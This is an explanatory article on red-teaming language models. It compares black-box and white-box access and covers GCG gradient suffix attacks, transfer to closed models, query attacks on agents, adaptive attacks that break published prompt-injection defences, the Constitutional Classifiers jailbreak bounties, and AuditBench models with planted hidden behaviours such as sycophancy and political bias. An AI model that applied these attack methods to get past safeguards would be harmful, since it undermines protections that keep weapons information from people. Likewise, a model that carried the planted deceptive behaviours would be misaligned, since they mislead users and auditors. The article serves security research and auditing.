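# Black-box and white-box red teaming of language models: what query-only access can and cannot reveal

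## What the tester can see, and what an attacker can see

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before someone else does. The term began in military exercises and passed into computer security, and AI developers now use it for tests of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A red team might try to get a model to explain how to make a weapon, leak private data, or obey instructions hidden in a web page. Developers do some of this work themselves and leave some to outside firms, academics and government institutes.

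Some testers can only send a model prompts and read its replies, as any customer can. Security researchers call this "black-box" testing. In "white-box" testing, testers can also inspect the model's internal calculations and retrain it. A tester's access affects which failures they are likely to find, and how much anyone can conclude if they find none.

### How a model turns a prompt into a reply

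A language model's software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer multiplies and adds the numbers in a fixed pattern to make new lists. The numbers that the layers multiply by are called weights. A large model has billions of weights, which the developer sets in training and which stay the same from one conversation to the next. The lists that come out of the layers are called activations, and they change with every prompt.

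At the end of the stack the model produces one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. If token *i* has the score *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability of coming next is

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*)

and its log-probability is the logarithm of *p<sub>i</sub>*. With a toy vocabulary of three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the log-probabilities to about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The software picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the whole calculation again for the next token until the reply is complete.

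Someone who reads only a model's reply can't see how likely that reply was. A model that refuses a request 51% of the time and one that refuses 99.9% of the time can look identical in a single exchange. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that testers can estimate such odds directly if they have log-probabilities, but must sample repeatedly if they don't.

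A gradient measures how much a chosen output would change if an input or weight changed slightly. Training depends on gradients, which the developer uses to adjust each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the model's error. An attacker who has the weights can also compute gradients for the prompt to learn which changes would make a forbidden reply more likely.

White-box testers also fine-tune, probe and steer models. Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights by training it further on a small set of examples. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect some property from the activations, such as whether a reply is a lie. Steering means adding or removing a direction in the activations while the model runs, to change its behaviour.

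### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) takes the categories of black, grey and white box from software testing and adds two more, "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box". It defines an audit as a structured evaluation of how well a model and the methods behind it meet stated requirements.

| Access | What the tester has | Techniques it adds |
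|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of the tester's choice, and the outputs | Test sets, hand-written attacks, automated attacks without gradients, attacks carried over from another model |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Any computation on the model, but no copy of the weights | Gradient-based attacks, attacks on the activations, study of internal mechanisms, fine-tuning |
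| White-box | The whole model: weights, activations, gradients, retraining | Copying the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, deployment details, internal test results | Checks on data and methods, tests aimed at gaps in the developer's own |

De facto white-box access addresses developers' fear that their model's weights will be stolen. The tester sends instructions to an interface on the developer's servers, which run them on the real model, so the weights never leave the servers. Casper and colleagues describe one version in which auditors get full use of a mock model and mock data, write their tests on those, and then submit the tests to run on the real model.

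Each level of access in the table, down to white-box, includes the levels above it. Outside-the-box access is separate, because documents don't let a tester run prompts, and having the weights may not tell them what was in the training data. This kind of access ranges from a model card (a short summary sheet) to full records of training and testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) extends the list to governance records, the allocation of computing power and interviews with staff.

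Others define these categories differently. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on defended models, uses "blackbox (with logits)" for a setting in which the attacker receives the scores for all possible tokens. Casper and colleagues would call that grey-box. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, also counts a model's returned confidence scores as part of ordinary query access. In its definitions for predictive systems such as classifiers, a grey-box attacker might know a model's architecture but not its weights. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an incident, uses "grey-box" for access to the logs, system prompts and tool records of a company that deploys another firm's model and cannot see the model's internals.

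Researchers classify fine-tuning differently. Casper and colleagues list it only under de facto white-box access and above. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, put fine-tuning on the tester's own data in the grey box and reserve the white box for fine-tuning in which the tester also writes the rule that determines how the weights change. A commercial service that accepts a file of examples and returns a tuned model to query fits better in the grey box, because its user never sees an activation or a gradient. Black-box access can also include more than an ordinary customer gets. Charnock and colleagues count a version of the model without training to refuse, the model's raw written reasoning, and the option to switch off safety filters.

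Readers can learn little from a label such as "black-box" on a published result without checking what the tester received from the model. A "black-box" attack that relied on scores for every token may be useless against a service that returns only text.

### The attacker's access and the tester's

The terms "black-box" and "white-box" can describe either an attacker's access or a tester's. A threat model describes what an attacker wants, can see, can change and can spend. A black-box threat model assumes an attacker who can only prompt the model, while a black-box test is one where the tester had only that access. People often confuse the two and assume that a product the public can reach only through a chat window should be tested through the same window.

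White-box access helps testers even when attackers can only query the model, because a string of characters found with gradients works just as well when an attacker types it in. Casper and colleagues argue that white-box audits are more useful for finding problems even in a system that will only ever run as a black box. A query-only attacker can also use gradients to compute an attack on an openly available model, then try the result on the closed one. Attackers have more time, too. Outside evaluators often get about a week with a new model, as Charnock and colleagues report, while attackers have as long as the product stays on the market.

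*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument from engineering. Builders design a structure to carry several times the load they expect, and the paper proposes that language models likewise be tested under stresses more extreme than those of normal use, including changes to the weights and activations. Nasr and colleagues follow an old convention of cryptography and assume an attacker who knows the design of the defence and has plenty of computing power. They want to learn whether a defence works at all, and a weaker attacker may fail because of a limited budget rather than because the defence is sound. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours does not offer the kind of security that cryptography does. NIST similarly justifies studying white-box attacks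 as a way to test a system against the worst adversary it could meet.

Extra access makes a tester's results harder to interpret. Suppose a tester fine-tunes a model and it then answers questions on dangerous biology that it used to refuse. The tester has good evidence that fine-tuning can bring out the knowledge, provided the training examples did not supply it. The tester still doesn't know whether any prompt would bring it out of the original model, which Che and colleagues treat as a question to settle by experiment. They distinguish how vulnerable a model is to people who can alter it from what alterations can teach a tester about prompts that nobody has thought of yet.

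Some attackers can alter a model as well as query it. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them, compute gradients and fine-tune away the refusals. A leak has the same effect, and Casper and colleagues cite the image generator Stable Diffusion as an example. Customers can also alter a closed model if its developer sells fine-tuning as a service. Che and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. A tester who uses only prompts on these models underestimates what an attacker can do. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 and Llama 3, but according to Che and colleagues, its reported red teaming did not include attacks that alter the model.

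### What a search can prove

The main strength of red teaming by query is that a single harmful reply proves the model can produce one. The tester needs neither special access nor a theory of how the model works, and another person can usually check the result by repeating the prompt.

A search that turns up nothing is much harder to read. Let *X* be the set of all possible prompts, *S* the prompts that the tester tried, and *h(x)* a measure of how harmful the model's reply to prompt *x* is. Then

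max<sub>x∈S</sub> *h(x)* ≤ max<sub>x∈X</sub> *h(x)*.

The worst behaviour found in a test is a lower bound on the model's worst behaviour, as Che and colleagues put it. More prompts can raise the bound, but the tester can't tell from it how far below the true worst case it lies. Testers also can't try every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>100</sup> prompts of twenty tokens, and a billion queries would cover one part in 10<sup>91</sup> of them. Because the model draws its tokens at random, a prompt that failed once may also work when it is tried again.

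Casper and colleagues conclude that no finite number of queries can support a guarantee about a black box without further assumptions. The same inequality applies to white-box search. Gradients help the tester choose a better *S*, but an attack algorithm that finds nothing has still searched only part of *X*, and the next algorithm may find a failure there.

White-box access can add evidence about the mechanism behind a model's answers. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's habit of pandering to its user. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model answers differently when users say they are conservative or liberal. Queries alone let the auditor compare pairs of answers, while access to the activations also lets the auditor train a probe to tell the two kinds of user apart. If no probe can do this, the model seems to lack the information it would need to pander.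 That is stronger evidence than many matching answers, but not proof, because a probe may fail for lack of good training data or because the information is in a form it cannot read. Casper and colleagues themselves call these methods imperfect.

Whether queries can support a claim depends on how it is worded. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as a comparison of evidence with a specified claim, within a stated scope. Its example is an image classifier that must keep a required accuracy when the test images carry a specified amount of noise. Queries can support that claim because it specifies the inputs and the standard. Similarly, a large enough random sample of requests of a given type can support the claim "The model refuses at least 99 per cent of requests of this type." But no sample can establish the claim "No prompt will get the model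 to help."

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat testing as a hypothesis test and compare the starting hypothesis to a legal presumption. The comparison helps interpret a test that finds no failures. If the law presumes that a model complies until someone shows otherwise, a short test with no failures leaves that presumption in place, and the developer has nothing more to do. The same test may be far too little if the developer must prove compliance.

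### The argument over query access

Casper and colleagues object to purely black-box audits first because the input space is so large that auditors must guess which prompts matter. Their other objections are more practical. Auditors with only query access cannot test the parts of a system separately, so they cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. A developer who learns what the test contains can patch the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw. When auditors ask a language model to explain its decisions, the explanations tend not to match how it reached them. Finding a failure by query also gives little help in fixing it, beyond providing an example to add to the training data.

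They concede that some black-box attacks on language models compete well with white-box ones, because text is made of discrete words. An attacker can change a pixel's colour slightly but can't move partway from one word to another, so gradients are a less direct guide to a better prompt than to a better image. But they argue that the two kinds of method find different things. People and chatbots tend to write attacks in ordinary language, while gradient methods can produce strings that look like gibberish, which hardly anyone would think of by hand.

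Cen and Alur ask what minimum access an auditor needs. They consider access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's "skeleton" (its architecture without the weights) and the finished model. The first three are not enough, because developers can train many different models from the same data, with the same procedure or on the same architecture, and those models may differ in accuracy, fairness or robustness. Only the finished model gives evidence about the system that people will use. Query access is the weakest form of access to the finished model, and Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least that. They compare query access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component.

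Black-box testing may be a necessity, but some also see advantages in it. It exposes few trade secrets, and the auditor can try situations that have not yet arisen, before release if need be. Because the test does not depend on the architecture, one standard procedure can be used on many systems and can still work after a redesign. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that outsiders in general often see behaviour in real use that controlled tests inside the company miss.

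The two papers disagree less than their titles and summaries suggest. Cen and Alur treat black-box access as a necessary minimum, but they say it does not suffice in every context because it cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. The papers differ over what further access to grant. Casper and colleagues want white-box and outside-the-box access wherever an audit calls for close scrutiny. Cen and Alur would add access based on the evidence each test requires, and think full access to the training pipeline is often unnecessary.

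The results of a black-box audit are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice only if the auditor's queries reach the same model that the public uses, and if the model behaves the same way under test. Cen and Alur overstate the case by writing that the match is guaranteed without these conditions. A dishonest developer could break the first one. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how hard this is to catch by simulating audits with varying amounts of access, data and computing power. In one simulation, the developer of a small classifier sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The auditor trained a detector to spot the swaps, and its performance was measured as the chance that it ranked a swapped response as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing would give 0.5. With only the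 classifier's yes-or-no output, the detector stayed at about 0.5 however much data it had. Access to both the classifier's scores and its internal activations raised the detector's average performance by roughly 0.2.

In their other experiments, the value of internal access depended on the task. For estimating a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, internal access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor's own model was reasonably large. One would expect this, since the gap is a property of the outputs. Internal access helped more in detecting lies by four open-weight language models. A detector with 3,000 labelled transcripts but no activations scored 0.90 on the same scale, slightly below the 0.92 of a detector with 100 transcripts and the activations of one layer. Using more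 layers improved the score very little on average.

The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lie that were absent from their training data. With full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The detectors for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance on lies in which a model changes its answer under pressure. If a probe detects no lies, an auditor can therefore rule out, at best, lies like those in the training set. The simulated auditors could read activations but could not compute gradients or retrain the models, so these experiments did not test the attacks and fine-tuning that much of Casper and colleagues' case depends on.

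## Searching for harmful prompts with gradients and with queries

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Until 2023, people wrote nearly all working jailbreaks by hand, and researchers had little success automating the work. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) then introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm for attackers who have a model's weights. GCG adds a short suffix to a forbidden request and uses gradients to choose changes to the suffix until the model complies, by which point the suffix is mostly gibberish.

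### What a gradient adds to the search

An algorithm can't improve a suffix step by step if its only feedback is "refused" or "complied". Zou and colleagues instead measured the probability that the model would open its reply by agreeing and restating the request, because a model that starts this way usually goes on to answer. If *x* is the whole prompt and *y* is the agreeable opening, GCG tries to reduce the loss

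*L*(*x*) = −log *p*(*y* | *x*).

They decided against using a complete harmful answer as *y* because most requests have many possible answers, and a suffix fitted to one of them would be little use for other requests. A single word of agreement was too loose a target, since a suffix can get a model to agree by changing the subject.

The suffix has 20 tokens, and Vicuna and Llama 2, the open-weight models in the main experiments, have vocabularies of 32,000. An attacker who wants to change one token therefore has 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 options. Without gradients, the attacker would have to run the model once for each option to find the best one. With the weights, the attacker can do a single backward pass, a calculation that runs from the loss back through the layers to the prompt. It produces a slope *g<sub>i</sub>*(*v*) for every position *i* and every token *v*. Replacing token *u* with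 token *v* at position *i* should then change the loss by roughly

Δ*L* ≈ *g<sub>i</sub>*(*v*) − *g<sub>i</sub>*(*u*),

and the attacker can rank all 640,000 options by this estimate.

The gradient ranks token replacements poorly, though, because it predicts the effect of a very small change and replacing a token is a large one. The loss may fall at the start of the path towards a new token and rise again before the end. GCG therefore tests many candidates at each step rather than simply making the top-ranked change. It shortlists the 256 top-ranked tokens for each position, which makes 5,120 options, and draws 512 of them at random. It runs the model on each, keeps the one with the lowest true loss, and computes a new gradient.

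In the experiments, GCG repeated this for 500 steps, so one suffix took 256,000 trial runs. Trying every option at every step would have taken 320 million. GCG uses the gradient to discard more than 99% of the options at each step, then searches the rest by trial and error. An attacker with log-probabilities but no gradients could still score the 512 trials at each step, but would have to choose them without the shortlist. An attacker who sees only text can't compute this loss directly.

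Gradient access alone did not guarantee a good search. In one test, the attacker had to make a model output each of 100 harmful strings exactly. GCG succeeded on 88% of them with Vicuna and 57% with Llama 2. AutoPrompt, an older method, succeeded on 25% and 3%. It uses the same gradients and had the same number of trials per step, but it picks one position in the prompt before each step and tries changes only there. Two other gradient methods, PEZ and GBDA, failed on every string with both models. All four methods had full access to the weights, so a white-box tester who used only PEZ or GBDA would have found no successful prompts in this test.

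GCG's results also varied with how the researchers used it. When they optimised a separate suffix for each of 100 harmful requests, it worked on 99% of the requests with Vicuna and 56% with Llama 2. A single "universal" suffix, optimised on 25 requests at once, worked on 98% of 100 new requests with Vicuna and 84% with Llama 2. The two tests used different requests, but the gap on Llama 2 is large enough to suggest that the first test understated the model's weakness, even though both used the same algorithm and access.

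*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) later tested GCG on open models of several sizes and found that it succeeded less often on larger ones. It also counted many more successes when it scored replies by how they began than when it used a language model to judge their meaning, because a model can begin by agreeing and then say nothing harmful.

### From open models to closed ones

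Attackers who lack a model's weights can use GCG only through a transfer attack, which carries a suffix over from an open model. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open chatbots, and tried them on commercial models with 388 harmful requests. They reported these success rates, in per cent:

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
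| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| With a suffix from Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| With a suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| With any of four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The last row has the most striking numbers, but there the researchers counted a request as a success if any of four suffixes worked. For Google's PaLM 2, they also drew eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful. Even so, the suffixes came from small open models, and the attackers needed only a few queries to each closed model.

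The attack transferred unevenly to closed models and almost never worked on Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suggest that it did well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies, which may have given the two models similar weaknesses. They also found that over 500 steps, the loss on the open models kept falling, but the success rate on the closed models rose in the first half of the run and then declined. The suffix had begun to exploit peculiarities of the open models that the closed ones did not share.

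One small experiment combined the gradient attack with manual rewording. One of the researchers took the requests that still failed on GPT-3.5 and spent up to 30 seconds on each. Nearly all of them then worked. Testers who used only the suffixes would have recorded these requests as safe.

Reports from 2025 and 2026 are much less favourable to transfer. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025), which used a different set-up, measured rates of 17% on GPT-4 and 15.5% on GPT-3.5. *TAO-Attack* (2026) introduced an improved gradient attack. A suffix optimised on Vicuna worked 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but rates stayed low on GPT-4 Turbo and two of Google's Gemini models. All of these models are now old. The choice of open model also matters. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that suffixes from a version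 of Llama 3.2 with stronger safety training transferred to the less guarded Qwen better than suffixes from Qwen transferred to Llama.

The best evidence on newer models comes from *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026). The paper studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else, such as an email or a web page. The targets were agents, models that can use tools to send messages or move money. Attacks that GCG optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. Attacks optimised on several tasks at once transferred well to new tasks on the same model, so the difficulty was in transferring between models.

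An attack developed without access to the target can still succeed in some settings. *STACK* (2025) attacked systems that use separate filters to check a model's inputs and outputs. With queries to the target system, its attack succeeded on 71% of a set of clearly harmful requests. A version optimised only on other models succeeded on 33%.

So a developer can't assume that secret weights prevent gradient attacks, but these results suggest that GCG suffixes from small open models are a weak threat to newer closed ones such as GPT-5. They also make a failed transfer attack poor evidence of safety. The suffix may fail because the two models differ, and one optimised on the closed model itself might still work, but testing that requires access to the closed model's gradients.

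Better gradient attacks may also appear. *Claudini* (2026) gave AI agents more than 30 published attack algorithms and told them to invent better ones, with a fixed amount of computing power to test each. Against an open-weight safety model from OpenAI, the new algorithms succeeded on up to 80% of requests about weapons of mass destruction that the agents had not worked on, while no existing algorithm exceeded 50%.

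### Gradients and queries on the same target

Hofer and colleagues also compared GCG with Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which needs only queries. TAP uses one language model to write attacks and a second to score the target's responses from 1 to 10. The first model sees the score and the response, writes several variations, drops the weak ones and tries again. Both attacks had to make an agent carry out a harmful action, and software checked whether it had done so, for example whether an email had gone out. The test covered 80 pairs of tasks across office work, banking, travel and team chat.

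On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the query attack (TAP) succeeded 45.2% of the time and the gradient attack (GCG) 24.1%, even though TAP had less access to the model. Hofer and colleagues attribute GCG's lower success rate to the instability of its search under a reasonable computing budget. The two attacks also aimed at different things. GCG raised the probability of a sentence in which the agent agrees to act, because the exact text of a tool command worked less well as a target. TAP could use any information in the response to guide its search, including signs of partial progress.

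But TAP also had an advantage unrelated to its access to the target: its attacks were written by GPT-5, which has learned from human text how people persuade and deceive. Weaker models wrote less effective attacks, and some models with safety training refused to write them. The experiment therefore compares a gradient search from scratch with a query search by a capable model. It does not show that gradients are useless to an attacker who has both gradients and a capable model. When GPT-5 was the target, GCG could not run, and TAP succeeded only about 5% of the time.

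### Twelve defences and the attacks that broke them

A failed attack may only mean that the attack was weak, so in October 2025 Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences as hard as they could. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had typically tested the defences with a fixed list of old attack prompts, or with a standard algorithm such as GCG without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted for a particular defence.

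They had four kinds of attacker:

- The gradient attacker ran GCG and needed the weights.
- The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model without safety training. It made five attempts in a row at each target, with a score after each, and repeated this in 32 separate sessions. The researchers then adjusted the attacker's own weights to favour what had worked. The scores relied on the target's token probabilities, so this attack needed grey-box access.
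- The search attacker kept a pool of promising attacks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new variations on them. It used the target's text and tool commands, along with a score from another language model. Against filters, it also received the filter's verdict and confidence score.
- The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and its use of tools, but did not know which model they faced or whether it had a defence.

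The automated attacks gave these results:

| Defence | How it is meant to work | Attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with special symbols | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside material | Search | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an instruction optimised against known jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
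| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injected instructions | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injected instructions | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate classifier | Search | 90% or more |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | Search | 71% |
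| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a dummy task and compares its actions | Search | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |

The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each one and mostly kept the benchmark from its original paper. Success on StruQ meant making the model print a chosen phrase, while success on MetaSecAlign meant making an agent take a harmful action. The rates also depended on the underlying model. The same search succeeded against PIGuard 71% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 49% of the time with GPT-5 Mini. PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%, so it gained some of its resistance by making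 the model less useful.

Against MELON, the search attack had a 76% success rate without any information about the defence. The rate rose to 95% when the researchers gave the attacker the paper and the implementation. Both count as outside-the-box access, and the attacker did not need gradients to use them.

Human contestants together did better than the search attack on the 29 scenarios that both had tried. At least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while the search, with up to 800 queries per scenario, succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the contestants because it pools all their attempts, whereas the search had only one run. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The contest is good evidence that the defences could be broken, but weaker evidence that a typical human tester would break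 them.

### Why gradients worked better on images

For years the strongest attacks in machine learning used gradients. Image classifiers take in pixel values, and an attacker can follow the gradient by changing thousands of pixels slightly at once. Nasr and colleagues recall that simple algorithms of this kind, which needed little computation, broke defences for image models far more effectively than any person could. Researchers expected similar results when they turned to language models.

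Gradients are harder to use on text because words are discrete and a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect on the reply. Gradient methods have to convert a direction in the model's internal numbers back into tokens, which loses much of the information in the gradient. They are also slow and need a lot of tuning. People and language models can instead use the meaning of the text, for example by presenting a harmful action as a routine step in the user's task. Nasr and colleagues therefore call current gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work on the text directly.

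Their own experiments provide little evidence on this, however. They used GCG on only one of the 12 defences, RPO, where it reached 96%, nearly as high as reinforcement learning. The results of Hofer and colleagues support the judgement more directly, though only for small models and one budget.

Some defences make gradients uninformative without making the model safer. Researchers call this gradient masking. Suppose an image classifier first rounds every pixel value. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and doesn't help an attacker. The images that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker can find them by making larger changes and watching the output, or by using the gradients of a similar model that does no rounding. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner warned in a 2018 paper, cited by Nasr and colleagues, that such defences give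 a "false sense of security".

White-box testers can guard against this mistake by also running query attacks. If a query attack succeeds where the gradient attack failed, the failure came from the search and isn't evidence that the defence works. Data Sentinel missed almost no attacks in its designers' reported tests, which included GCG, but the reinforcement-learning attack later bypassed it in every case.

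Weak query attacks are just as misleading. MetaSecAlign let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. GPT-5 Mini, with no added defence, resisted every attack in the fixed set, but the search attack succeeded against it 75% of the time. Successful searches typically needed about 58 queries. The fixed attacks and the search both required only query access, so the difference came from how the attacker used it.

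Automated attacks can also overstate a weakness by exploiting the scoring. In one test on StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker learned to get a high score by repeating a phrase many times, since language models tend to echo repeated text. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand.

### What thousands of hours of queries support

The most detailed public record of long query-only testing concerns Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen the prompts going into Claude and the replies coming out. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trained them on examples that language models wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. Anthropic designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in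 a field. Someone trying to make a chemical weapon would need help with many steps, so one answer would not be enough.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The testers had ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could only send prompts, but Anthropic described the system's design to them and told them which of their answers had passed. About 183 people were active, and Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that they spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

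None of the 113 jailbreak reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail a model without safeguards would give. No report contained fully detailed answers to more than five questions, and no tester obtained them for more than six across all their reports. One report seemed to succeed at first, but it relied on a fault in the surrounding software that released up to 128 tokens after a classifier had flagged the reply. Many of the better reports relied on weaknesses in the grading, for instance with very long answers that happened to contain expected phrases.

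A simple calculation shows how much a clean record of this length could prove under generous assumptions. Suppose that every hour of testing had the same independent chance *r* of producing a universal jailbreak. The chance of finding none in *T* hours would be

*e*<sup>−*rT*</sup>,

which falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. With *T* = 4,720, a tester could rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate higher than about one jailbreak per 1,600 hours. At the low end of the estimate for *T*, the limit would be one per 1,100 hours. A clean record is therefore compatible with attackers finding about 60 universal jailbreaks in 100,000 hours, and a popular product could attract that much effort.

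The assumptions are also doubtful. Testers learn as they go, so later hours may be more productive than earlier ones, and real attackers may be more skilled or more patient. Sharma and colleagues note that their testers were only a subset of potential adversaries, and that the testers could earn their reward with answers at half the full level of detail and had little reason to look for a stronger attack. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so the record applied to a system too strict for Anthropic to have sold.

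Anthropic then opened a more practical version to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, so a five-day test would have had a clean record too. Four people passed in the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. The cash prizes Anthropic announced on the third day may have drawn more effort.

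Anthropic says the public test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could watch for people who repeatedly triggered them and fix weaknesses. Testers need this help to learn how the classifiers perform, but it makes the hours they took to break them a poor estimate of how long a real attacker would need.

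In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found more weaknesses in the earlier design. Testers had split harmful requests into harmless-looking pieces or disguised the replies so that a classifier could not understand them without the prompt. Anthropic's next version used an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the prompt. Later versions added a low-compute first check to decide which conversations needed closer attention. In the final version, this check is a probe on Claude's activations, so Anthropic used white-box access to build the defence, although the testers still had only queries.

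For these tests, Anthropic counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found by paid testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 at half detail |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 at half detail |
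| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | None at full detail |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | None at half detail |

The final version has the lowest rate, at about 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the earlier design, but its rate is based on only one vulnerability. If each attempt on the final version had carried the same independent risk as an attempt on the earlier design, testers would have expected 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. At the exchange classifier's rate, they would have found one or none about 48% of the time. The results are consistent with an improvement over the earlier design but don't firmly establish it, and they aren't enough to distinguish the final version's rate from the exchange classifier's.

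Long testing better supports a claim about how much work a jailbreak takes than a claim that none exists. In the earlier design, the testers who found universal jailbreaks reported spending 27 hours on average. The only universal jailbreak for the exchange classifier took 100 hours. In about 1,736 hours on the final version, testers found no universal jailbreak, and the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours. A developer can reasonably say that people like these testers, with these questions and this kind of feedback, need days of work to get close. This claim is useful because many would-be attackers will give up sooner.

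The paid programme's results may not hold for other attackers. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, February 2026) reports an automated attack that got past two production classifiers using only queries. The institute advises developers to look for suspicious patterns across many interactions.

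## Finding planted behaviours in 56 test models

Testers who look for jailbreaks know what they want the model to say. An auditor who suspects that a model picked up an unwanted habit in training has a harder task, because the habit may appear only when a particular subject comes up, and the auditor doesn't know which. Researchers can practise by planting habits in models themselves and counting how often an auditor finds the right one. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) did this with 56 models. Tools that worked only with text did better than those that read the model's activations, which is the strongest experimental evidence for auditing by query.

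### How the researchers made the models

All 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, show up in many replies, while others appear only in a specific context. For example, one model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic but treats everyone else normally.

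Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which researchers saw PRISM-4 behave this way. The model then began to act as the documents described.

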